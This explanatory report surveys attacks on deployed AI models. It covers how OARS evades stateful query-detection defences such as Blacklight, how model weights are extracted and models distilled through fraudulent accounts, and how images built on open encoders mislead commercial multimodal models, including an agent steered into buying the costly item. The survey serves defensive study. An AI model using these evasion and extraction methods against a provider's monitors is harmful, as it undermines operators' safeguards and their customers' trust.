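### One store for all customers

Counting how many accounts an attack needs is a useful measure only if accounts are hard to get. Li, Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers can create as many as they like. They pointed out that the 2019 design clears an account's stored queries after each alarm, so it flags fewer than 2% of the queries in an attack. When they let attackers continue after each detection, between 78% and 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded.

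Their own system, Blacklight, has one store for all customers and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. It has to compare each query with a very large number of others, so it reduces every image to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values into coarse bins 50 brightness steps wide, which removes most tiny changes.
2. It writes the values out in one long row and slides a window of 20 or 50 values along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 gives 3,053 overlapping pieces.
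3. It turns each piece into a number with a one-way hash function, which nobody can feasibly run backwards, mixed with a secret value that the operator changes regularly.
4. It keeps the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint, and rejects the query if more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint.

The same image always gives the same fingerprint, but an attacker without the secret value cannot predict which pieces of the image the fingerprint will include.

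Blacklight detected every run of five attacks on four image collections, usually within seven queries. When it also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. It falsely flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. An attacker could wait after each rejection until Blacklight cleared its store, which it does daily, but the fastest attack would then take 1,092 days.

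### An attack that learns from rejections

Feng and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit these rejections. Whether a query is rejected shows whether it was too similar to earlier ones. Their method, OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling), first uses these responses to find roughly the smallest spacing between queries that avoids rejection. It then runs an ordinary attack with that spacing and replaces any query that is still rejected with a new random one. The attacker does not need to know which defence is in place.

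They added this method to six existing attacks and tried them on Blacklight and on PIHA, a similar defence with a fingerprint designed for images. None of the six had succeeded against Blacklight without it. With the method added, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against each defence on each of three image collections. Some combinations did much worse, with the Boundary attack succeeding 38% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet, but an attacker needs only one that works.

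The extra cost was small. NES needed about 1,540 queries per CIFAR-10 image against Blacklight and about 900 against an undefended model, and the additional queries cost less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

The attackers did not need OARS to beat the 2019 design, because ordinary attacks had become more efficient. Square needed 2 accounts, SurFree 3 and HopSkipJump 21, compared with 288 for the earlier Boundary attack. The defence still reacted after about 50 queries, but by 2023 an attack could be nearly finished within that number.

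Feng and colleagues also tried obvious fixes. When they combined Blacklight with PIHA, 95% of Square attacks still got through. With other published image fingerprints, NES still succeeded at least 96% of the time. An operator could answer suspicious queries with random labels, but then an honest customer who sent the same picture twice might get two different answers. Raising Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 still let every attack succeed more than 63% of the time, and it increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with a million honest queries a day, that would increase wrong rejections from 2,000 to 9,000 a day.

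Text classifiers have the same problem. Blacklight reduced the success rate of a word-substitution attack on a film-review classifier from 100% to 0%. A version of OARS raised it to 78% but had to alter about a fifth of the words.

### Detection against false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that raising the threshold must eventually cause this problem. They consider a defence that turns images into features and flags two queries if their features are within a threshold τ of each other. The distance between two images' features is between K₁ and K₂ times the distance between the images themselves. The attacker adds random noise δ to an image that is already in the store.

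The proof has two halves. Since the features multiply distances by at least K₁, the defence can flag the noisy query only if the length of the noise, ‖δ‖, is at most τ/K₁. Since they multiply distances by at most K₂, any two honest images less than τ/K₂ apart cause a false alarm. If honest images are M apart on average, a false-alarm rate of F limits τ to K₂M/(1 − F). Putting the halves together gives

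detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K₂/K₁) · M/(1 − F)),

where P means the probability of what is in the brackets. Stronger noise lowers this ceiling, and tolerating more false alarms raises it. OARS exploits the first effect by spreading its queries out.

The ceiling on detection is loose, however. It is never lower than the probability that the noise is shorter than the average gap between honest images, and standard attacks use queries at least 20 times closer together than that gap. The theorem therefore rules out perfect detection only for very widely spaced queries. The experiments are more informative about real attacks. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA with collections of a million images and found that, at every noise level, a higher detection rate came with more false alarms.

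Honest customers' queries also contain similar images far more often than a collection of unrelated photographs does. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used frames from online videos of faces as queries, Blacklight wrongly flagged 32% of them and PIHA 24%. A company that checks video or security-camera footage could hardly use either.

### Looking at the whole series

Li, Zhang and colleagues designed query provenance analysis, a defence that examines groups of related queries instead of pairs. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are more alike than most pairs of legitimate queries. An attack tends to produce a large tree, in which clusters of noisy copies surround each point the attacker has reached, while legitimate queries form small scattered groups. The system adds up the similarities along the links in each group and uses a statistical test to find unusually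 high totals. A neural network trained on the shapes of such groups then removes false alarms.

OARS can keep every pair of queries below the similarity threshold, but it still has to send many related queries. Its average success rate fell to 4%, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. False alarms on the video frames fell to 0.23%.

The system checks only groups of more than 15 queries, and it did worst against attacks that sometimes finish within ten queries. On CIFAR-10, 20% of Square attacks with OARS still succeeded. Li, Zhang and colleagues also calculated that an attacker who waited for the store to be cleared each day would need 333 days, but they assumed an average of 6,721 queries per attack. By the same method, Square's 346 queries on ImageNet would take less than three weeks.

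*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) also uses the order of the queries, by checking how the soft labels (the scores for each category) change over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores drift, whereas the scores for successive frames from a security camera should vary without a trend. The system first groups similar queries, using a loose threshold and some randomness that makes it harder to probe. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the system uses a standard test to check whether the scores are correlated over time. The operator can do this even if customers receive only labels, because the model calculates the scores anyway.

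In one test with 100 sequences of camera images, Blacklight wrongly flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. The new system flagged none of them and detected all 100 attack sequences in each case. In longer streams that mixed attacks with photographs and camera images, it again detected practically every attack. Its false-alarm rate in these streams was zero on CIFAR-10 but averaged 6% on ImageNet, where many pictures have similar backgrounds. Blacklight's rate in the same test was 42%, but 6% is still too high for most services.

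The evidence that this system withstands adaptive attacks is weak. Lee and colleagues ran two attacks with OARS on 20 images from each collection, against the similarity stage alone, and none succeeded. But if an attack's true success rate were 10%, all 20 attempts would still fail about one time in eight. Their attacks failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded with the same two attacks on 82% and 98% of images, so Lee and colleagues' version of OARS was probably less effective than the original.

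Published results suggest that defences have recovered some of their effectiveness since 2023. The evidence is stronger for query provenance analysis, which was tested against six attacks on four image collections. However, its designers ran those tests themselves, as Blacklight's did, and the adaptive attacks they used predated the defence and were not designed to break up its trees of related queries. Stateful defences for other kinds of input have had similar successes. In malware detection, a query attack evaded earlier stateful defences at least 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded *MalProtect* (2023) at most about 18% of the time.

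### Many accounts and single attempts

An attacker with many accounts defeats any defence that keeps a separate record for each account. If the alarm goes off at 50 similar queries, an attacker who sends only 49 from each account never triggers it. SurFree, which averages 645 queries on ImageNet, would need 14 accounts. A single record shared by all accounts closes this gap, but it compares each customer's images with everyone else's, which makes false alarms more likely. The operator also has to clear it from time to time.

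Storing past queries doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one attempt, because there are no earlier queries to match it with. The attacker may have prepared the image on a surrogate model, or may not care which image the model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues note that their CIFAR-10 classifier was right 92% of the time, so anyone could find an error by sending it about 13 ordinary pictures. Detection also weakens as attacks get shorter. When Li, Shan and colleagues simulated attacks that finish in ten queries, Blacklight caught only 48% of the Boundary attacks and 31% of the label-only NES attacks.

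Larger changes to the image also help attackers avoid detection, and real attackers can often make them. With the limit on changes set at 0.2 instead of 0.05, Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks.

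## Can a closed model be copied or stolen?

Anyone who can query a closed model can copy part of it. How much they can copy depends on the model's size and on what its answers contain. An attacker can recover a simple classifier exactly from a few dozen answers, but a small neural network may take hundreds of millions of answers. No published attack has recovered all the weights of a large modern model this way. A competitor can instead train a new model on the closed model's answers, which copies some of the closed model's abilities but not its weights. Someone who steals the weight file gets the whole model, and the operator cannot undo the theft.

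### Three kinds of copy

An exact copy gives the same output as the original for every input, but its weights may differ. In many networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Attackers who "recover the weights" therefore recover a set that may differ from the original by changes of this kind.

A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on most inputs, including those the original gets wrong. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues stress in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) that this agreement does not show that the weights match.

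The loosest kind of copy is a new model that has gained some of the original's abilities. If the original and the copy each label 90% of images correctly, they may agree on every image or on as few as 80%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. A competitor cares mostly about accuracy, but an attacker looking for inputs the original gets wrong needs fidelity, meaning close agreement with the original, so that the copy can serve as a surrogate model for developing attacks.

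### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is the linear classifier described earlier, with its score converted into a probability. For an input with d values, it calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β)),

so an attacker has to find d weights and one constant, β. As Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out, anyone who sees p can reverse the formula:

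ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β.

Each answer gives one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries determine all d + 1 unknowns. With d = 2, the attacker needs three queries.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

The solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.5. The copy predicts a probability of 0.8176 for the input (1, 1), which the attacker can check with a fourth query. The first three points must not lie on one line, because queries such as (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal the sum of the two weights but not their individual values.

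Tramèr and colleagues tested copying on models they had trained themselves. They copied two-label models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies matched the originals on every input tested, and each would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's minimum price at the time. In models with more labels, each label has its own set of weights, so a digit classifier with 64 inputs and ten labels has 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns. The researchers copied one from Amazon's service with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for 7 cents. The price of such a copy does not depend on how much the owner spent on data and training.

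This simple case matters for image recognition because many developers put a small classifier on top of a published vision encoder. An attacker who has the same encoder can calculate the classifier's inputs. If the encoder summarises each image as 768 numbers and the classifier is a two-label logistic regression, 769 sufficiently varied images are enough in principle to recover the classifier. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 attack that recovered the private final layer of models built this way. The equations no longer hold exactly if the developer has also retrained the encoder.

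A copy can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face-recognition model trained on 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the model directly would take about 800,000 queries. They used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy, then reconstructed the faces from the copy without querying the original again.

### Recovering whole neural networks

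Most exact attacks on neural networks target those that use the ReLU function, which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is linear except where a neuron switches on or off, and an attacker can use these switching points to find the weights. A network with one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output) calculates

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

A neuron adds nothing to the slope of the model's output while it is off, but when it switches on, it adds its input weights multiplied by its output weight. The attacker uses finite differences to measure the slope on both sides of the switching point, and the change gives the neuron's input weights apart from their scale and sign. A further step determines the sign. In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its outputs and then treats the second layer as the first, so errors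 in one layer carry over into the next.

This works almost perfectly on networks with one hidden layer. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) reports copies that agreed with the original on all test images for networks with fewer than 200,000 weights, and on over 99% for larger ones. Depth is a much greater obstacle than size. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), the best earlier method could not get past the third of eight hidden layers in a network with only 16 neurons per layer, even with perfect copies of the preceding layers. The paper's own method reached deeper layers.

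Chen, Tang and colleagues extended these attacks to the networks typically used for image recognition in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026). These networks have convolutional layers, in which one small grid of weights slides across the picture, and usually max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. Pooling hides many of the switching points, so the attack also uses the points where two values in a block tie for the largest. On a modern version of LeNet-5, a digit classifier from 1998 with about 62,000 weights, the attack recovered all the convolutional layers and 93% of the weights in the next layer, with errors of at most about 0.00000002.

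The attack took about 166 million queries, or roughly 2,700 per weight, whereas copying a logistic regression model takes about one per weight. At the query prices given earlier, the attack would cost between $166,000 and $250,000, far more than training a digit classifier from scratch.

Earlier attacks on convolutional networks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can work out the architecture from the recovered weights. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only one patch of the image, so its weights are zero everywhere else. The size of the patch gives the size of the sliding grid, and the distance between patches gives the length of its steps. The researchers recovered the architecture of every network they tested, using only the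 queries needed to recover the weights.

Hiding the scores does not rule out exact extraction. The border between two labels bends where a neuron switches on or off, and an attacker who sees only labels can trace these bends. The attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) uses them to recover a network one layer at a time, assuming the attacker has already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. Ito, Miura and Todo recovered whole networks from labels alone in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). These networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this does not show how well they agree on real pictures.

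Ito and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, that the network calculates with high precision and that it accepts any numbers as input. An image-moderation API accepts only whole brightness steps, which are too coarse to locate a switching point precisely. Results are much weaker on harder images. When Biswas and colleagues rebuilt two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images, even though the researchers used inside information that a real attacker would lack. For now, exact extraction threatens small models and simple final layers, not a typical commercial image classifier with millions of weights.

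### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a much larger commercial model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a list g of h numbers, where h is called the hidden width, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token it knows:

z = Wg.

A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a hidden width, h, of only a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, the final layer's weight matrix. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, all the lists would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker can find h by collecting more than h lists and counting the independent directions in them. The attacker can also use the lists to recover the final layer as WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

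Commercial services did not return complete lists of token scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. Researchers could reconstruct the rest of the list by using this bias to push different tokens into the top five.

In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", researchers found, with OpenAI's permission, that its models ada and babbage had hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and they recovered the final layers for $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting those versions' final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000 but did not do so, and they kept the widths secret at OpenAI's request.

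OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had found the attack about ten times cheaper for a customer who could use biases and see log-probabilities at the same time. Yet *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still allowed biases and returned the log-probability of the top token. A customer could find any other token's score by searching for the smallest bias that put it first. If biases go up to 100, this takes about 17 queries for a precision of 0.001. For a model with a hidden width of 4,096, the attack would require nearly 17 million scores, and so about 285 million queries.

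Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get from the final layer to earlier ones. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

### Distillation at scale

In distillation, the copier trains another model using only the closed model's ordinary answers as training data. With an image classifier, the copier can use the service's labels instead of having people label the images. With a language model, the copier can collect finished answers, the reasoning behind them, or the model's grades for another model's work. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the technique is not suspicious in itself.

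In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, computer vision |
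| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

These figures come to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so limiting each account would have achieved little. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence.

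OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a letter to a committee of the US Congress (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

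China's commerce ministry rejected the US agencies' claims as groundless and without legal basis. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote the ministry as calling distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers doubted an earlier accusation about Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence and the model's own technical innovations.

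It is impossible to tell from the volumes alone how much the accused companies gained. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 words, the total would be 16 billion words, whereas large language models are trained on trillions. Distillation on this scale could teach a model particular skills but could not replace the rest of its training.

A distilled model does not have the original's weights and need not share its architecture. It learns mainly what the copier chose to ask about. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible, since a copier can leave refusals out of the training data, but Anthropic published no test of it. If the copier kept the refusals, the distilled model would probably learn some of them. The copier can also add restrictions. Anthropic believes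 that DeepSeek used Claude's rewritten answers to train its models to steer conversations away from topics censored in China.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

Rounding the scores is the easiest defence, but it gives simple models little protection. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked far better than attacks that used only labels. In the example with d = 2, rounding to two places gives w₁ = 1.95, w₂ = −0.98 and β = 0.49, and the border between the labels barely moves. Rounding is a greater obstacle to the score-based attacks on deep networks, which depend on measuring tiny changes in slope. It also means that honest customers can no longer rank cases the model is nearly certain about, since 0.9996 and 0.9951 both become 1.00.

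An operator can also add random noise to the scores. An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the results, and four repetitions halve it. This fails if the operator always adds the same noise for the same input. Both kinds of noise give honest customers less accurate scores. If the operator returns only labels, customers get no scores. This restriction raised the number of queries in Tramèr and colleagues' attacks by a factor of 50 to 100, but attacks on their smallest models still needed only a few thousand.

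Removing a language model's bias setting would stop Carlini and colleagues' attack, but some customers use the setting to control the form of the output. The researchers suggest letting customers block tokens instead, which would preserve some of that control. They also propose that the operator add false dimensions to the final layer so that the model appears wider than it is, which would have almost no effect on customers. They made a version of GPT-2 with a width of 768 look as if it had a width of 1,024.

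Operators can make distillation harder by hiding reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. This also makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong, and the protection is incomplete. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces.

Anthropic also looks for coordinated accounts, because a single distillation prompt can look like an ordinary request for data analysis. Hooda and colleagues mention a stateful defence that can force a model thief to open as many as 65 accounts, far fewer than the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's case. Stricter identity checks make new accounts harder to get, but they also burden honest applicants. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups.

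Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner prove copying after it has happened. To watermark an image classifier, the owner makes it give odd labels to a secret set of pictures, and a model trained on its answers may learn those labels too. If there are 100 secret pictures and an unrelated model would give each odd label at most 10% of the time, the chance that it matches 40 or more is less than one in a trillion. To watermark a text model, the owner can use a secret key to make it slightly favour certain words, then look for the same preference in a suspected copy. To fingerprint a model, the owner looks for unusual answers that it shares with the suspected copy, without having planted them.

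Watermarks give honest users a few deliberately wrong labels or a slightly narrower choice of words, while fingerprints leave the answers unchanged. But a copier can often weaken a watermark by training the copy further or filtering the answers. In 2021, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues tested published watermarks for image classifiers against many removal methods and concluded that none was robust in practice. A match is also weaker evidence of deliberate distillation if the answers have spread across the web, because another developer may have collected them by accident.

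A service's terms can forbid customers to train competing models on its answers. To enforce the terms, the operator has to identify the customer and find a court with power over them, which is difficult when the customer uses a false name and a reseller in another country. Broad terms may also deter honest customers from training small models for their own use. Computer Weekly adds that people have accused the US developers themselves of training on others' data without permission, which weakens their moral case.

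### Stolen and leaked weights

None of these defences helps if someone takes the weight file. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early access. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, which could help trace the leak but could not stop people from downloading the file. The second leak, and probably the first, came from someone with legitimate access.

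*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees, breaking into buildings and exploiting unknown software flaws. It defines five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal groups and many insiders, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. According to the report, no developer could reach the fifth level at the time without help from governments. Its recommendations include keeping few copies of the weights, letting few people access them and hardening the software through which employees use the model, measures that slow down the developer's own researchers more than its customers.

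Limiting the speed of outgoing data also makes large models harder to steal. Kimi K3's weights, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and 18 days at one megabyte per second. An image classifier with 25 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes, which could be copied in less than a second at the faster speed. A limit strict enough to protect such a classifier would leave almost no room for the service's ordinary traffic.

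A leak permanently turns a closed system into an open one, because nobody can recall the copies. The operator can still replace the model in its own service, which should make attacks calculated on the leaked weights less effective there. Mądry and colleagues found that an attack works less well on a model with the same design but different weights. Replacing the model doesn't prevent misuse of the leaked copies, which anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run indefinitely.

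## Do attacks built on open models work on closed ones?

Attacks built on open models often work on closed ones, even if the attacker has never seen the closed model's weights or sent it a trial query. In tests published in 2026, slightly altered images made recent commercial models describe the wrong subject in more than half of cases. The success rate depends on the attack method, how many surrogate models the attacker combines and what the attacker wants the closed model to do. Some kinds of attack hardly transfer. An operator can train a closed image classifier to resist transfer attacks with little loss of accuracy, provided its weights stay secret.

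### Why separately trained models share errors

An attack built on one classifier often works on another from a different developer, even though the two have different weights. One reason is that their training data is similar. Photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label. People don't notice these patterns, and a small change can reverse them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) calls them non-robust features. Because they are part of the data, classifiers trained on separate samples of similar photographs tend to learn many of the same ones. A change that reverses such a pattern misleads every classifier that relies on it.

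To test this idea, the researchers slightly altered each training image until an existing classifier put it in a wrong category, then labeled the image with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might have the label "cat". New classifiers trained only on these images still learned to label many ordinary photographs correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the categories. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original classifier.

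*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares two models through their gradients for the same image. Let g be the target's gradient and ĝ the surrogate's, and suppose the attacker may change the image by a total length r. If r is small, a change that follows the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about

r · ‖g‖ · cos(g, ĝ),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. An attacker with the target's own weights would raise the loss by r · ‖g‖, so the cosine gives the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

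A surrogate can be useful even if its gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's gradient. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, a random change typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the target's gradient, so the surrogate's gradient would be 39 times as effective as a random change. The formula also shows that a target with small gradients is harder to attack from any surrogate. In experiments on handwritten 8s and 9s, pairs of models with better-aligned gradients also had more similar adversarial examples.

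Researchers disagree about which features models share. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) argues that models mainly share features that people can recognise, while each model learns its own imperceptible ones. In the 2019 account, the shared features are the imperceptible ones. Transfer attacks usually succeed on some images and fail on others, which suggests that models share some of these features but not all. The 2023 paper also points out that some attacks end at a sharp peak in the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't have.

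Adversarial examples do not always transfer between two vulnerable models. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a simple change that can mislead several kinds of model, which is to move an image away from the average of its own category and towards the average of another. It also presents a task on which linear and quadratic models both have adversarial examples, but these do not transfer between them.

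Training models to resist attacks can make them more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the parts of an image to which different classifiers were most sensitive. These parts overlapped consistently between adversarially trained classifiers, even ones with different architectures, but had almost nothing in common when either classifier in a pair had ordinary training. Between adversarially trained classifiers, plain PGD attacks transferred about as well as the best method designed for transfer. This fits the earlier result from Mądry and colleagues, whose resistant model lost far more accuracy to attacks built on another resistant model than to attacks built on an ordinary one. An attacker who faces an adversarially trained target should therefore choose an adversarially trained surrogate.

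Many multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, share a further weakness because they use CLIP's vision encoder or a close relative. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that altered images do their damage mainly through the encoder, which passes misleading features to the language model. An image that misleads one encoder may therefore mislead other models built on the same encoder, even if their language models differ. A company that keeps its language model secret can still be vulnerable if its encoder was built from a published one.

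### Attacking the vision encoder

A multimodal model answers in free text, so there is no single correct label for the attacker to push it away from. Attackers usually aim at the encoder instead. They take an ordinary image x and a different target image x*, and look for a small change δ that makes the encoder's output for x resemble its output for x*. With several surrogate encoders, f₁ to f_M, the objective is to minimise

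Σₘ [1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x*))], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Suppose an encoder describes an image with two numbers, giving (1, 0) for a photograph of a cat and (0, 1) for one of a lorry. The cosine between them is 0, so the distance is 1. If the attacker can change the cat picture until the encoder outputs (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with the lorry's numbers rises to 0.8 and the distance falls to 0.2. A language model that receives the new numbers will probably describe a lorry, although people still see a cat. The attacker needs only the encoders to do this, not the language model.

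Using several surrogates helps because the attacker wants a change that works on encoders in general. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 5, with the private parts at right angles to the shared part and to one another. A single surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.20 with the shared direction. Averaging the gradients of three surrogates raises the cosine to 0.33, and averaging five raises it to 0.41, because averaging shrinks the combined private part but not the shared one. Real surrogates are less independent than this. Two versions of CLIP share features that other encoders lack, so adding a second version helps less than adding an unrelated encoder.

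### Tests on commercial models in 2026

The most recent large test comes from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired 1,000 ordinary images with 1,000 randomly chosen target photographs and used a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their surrogates were the published vision encoder DINOv2, the small open multimodal model InternVL3-1B and three versions of CLIP.

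The attack adds to the basic objective by matching details in parts of the image as well as the encoder's overall summary. It also optimises the change under varied brightness and colour, so that it relies less on how one surrogate processes images. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, the average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 69.2% without the detail matching, and to 67.5% without the variation in brightness and colour.

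The researchers asked the closed model for short descriptions of the altered image and the target image. A second model, GPT-4o, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The researchers told it to give 0.5 or more only if both described the same subject, and they counted any such rating as a success. In August 2026, they tested five recent commercial models this way and compared their attack with two methods published earlier that year.

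| Closed model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

With 1,000 pairs per model, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the differences between the three companies' models are real. The tests do not explain them, because the companies do not disclose their encoders. Secrecy seems to have offered only modest protection. The same attack averaged 75.0% on six slightly older commercial models and 86.3% on six open ones. The figure for open models is higher partly because two of them belong to the same family as one of the surrogates.

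In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in May with the same budget and very similar grading. Their attack used three versions of CLIP and succeeded on 44.5% of pairs with GPT-5.4, 50.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.6. Switching on the models' reasoning modes changed these rates by less than three percentage points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before reasoning starts, so reasoning can't recover it.

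They also repeated the attack with a single surrogate, and its success rate fell sharply. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) had found the same pattern in April on a different task. They built 200 simulated shopping pages, each with a cheap and an expensive product, and altered the picture of the expensive one by at most 8/255. GPT-4o received a screenshot and an instruction to buy the cheapest item, and the attack succeeded if GPT-4o chose the expensive one. Without an attack, it chose the expensive product 2% of the time.

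| Study | Closed model | One surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Kang | GPT-4o | 13% or 16% | 41% with two, 43% with three, 45% with four |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 6% | 44.5% with three |
| Yuan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 50.8% with three |
| Yuan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 76.8% with three |

In Qian and Kang's test, most of the gain came from adding a second surrogate. An attacker therefore needs only a few good open models, and publishing another probably adds little unless its encoder differs from those already available.

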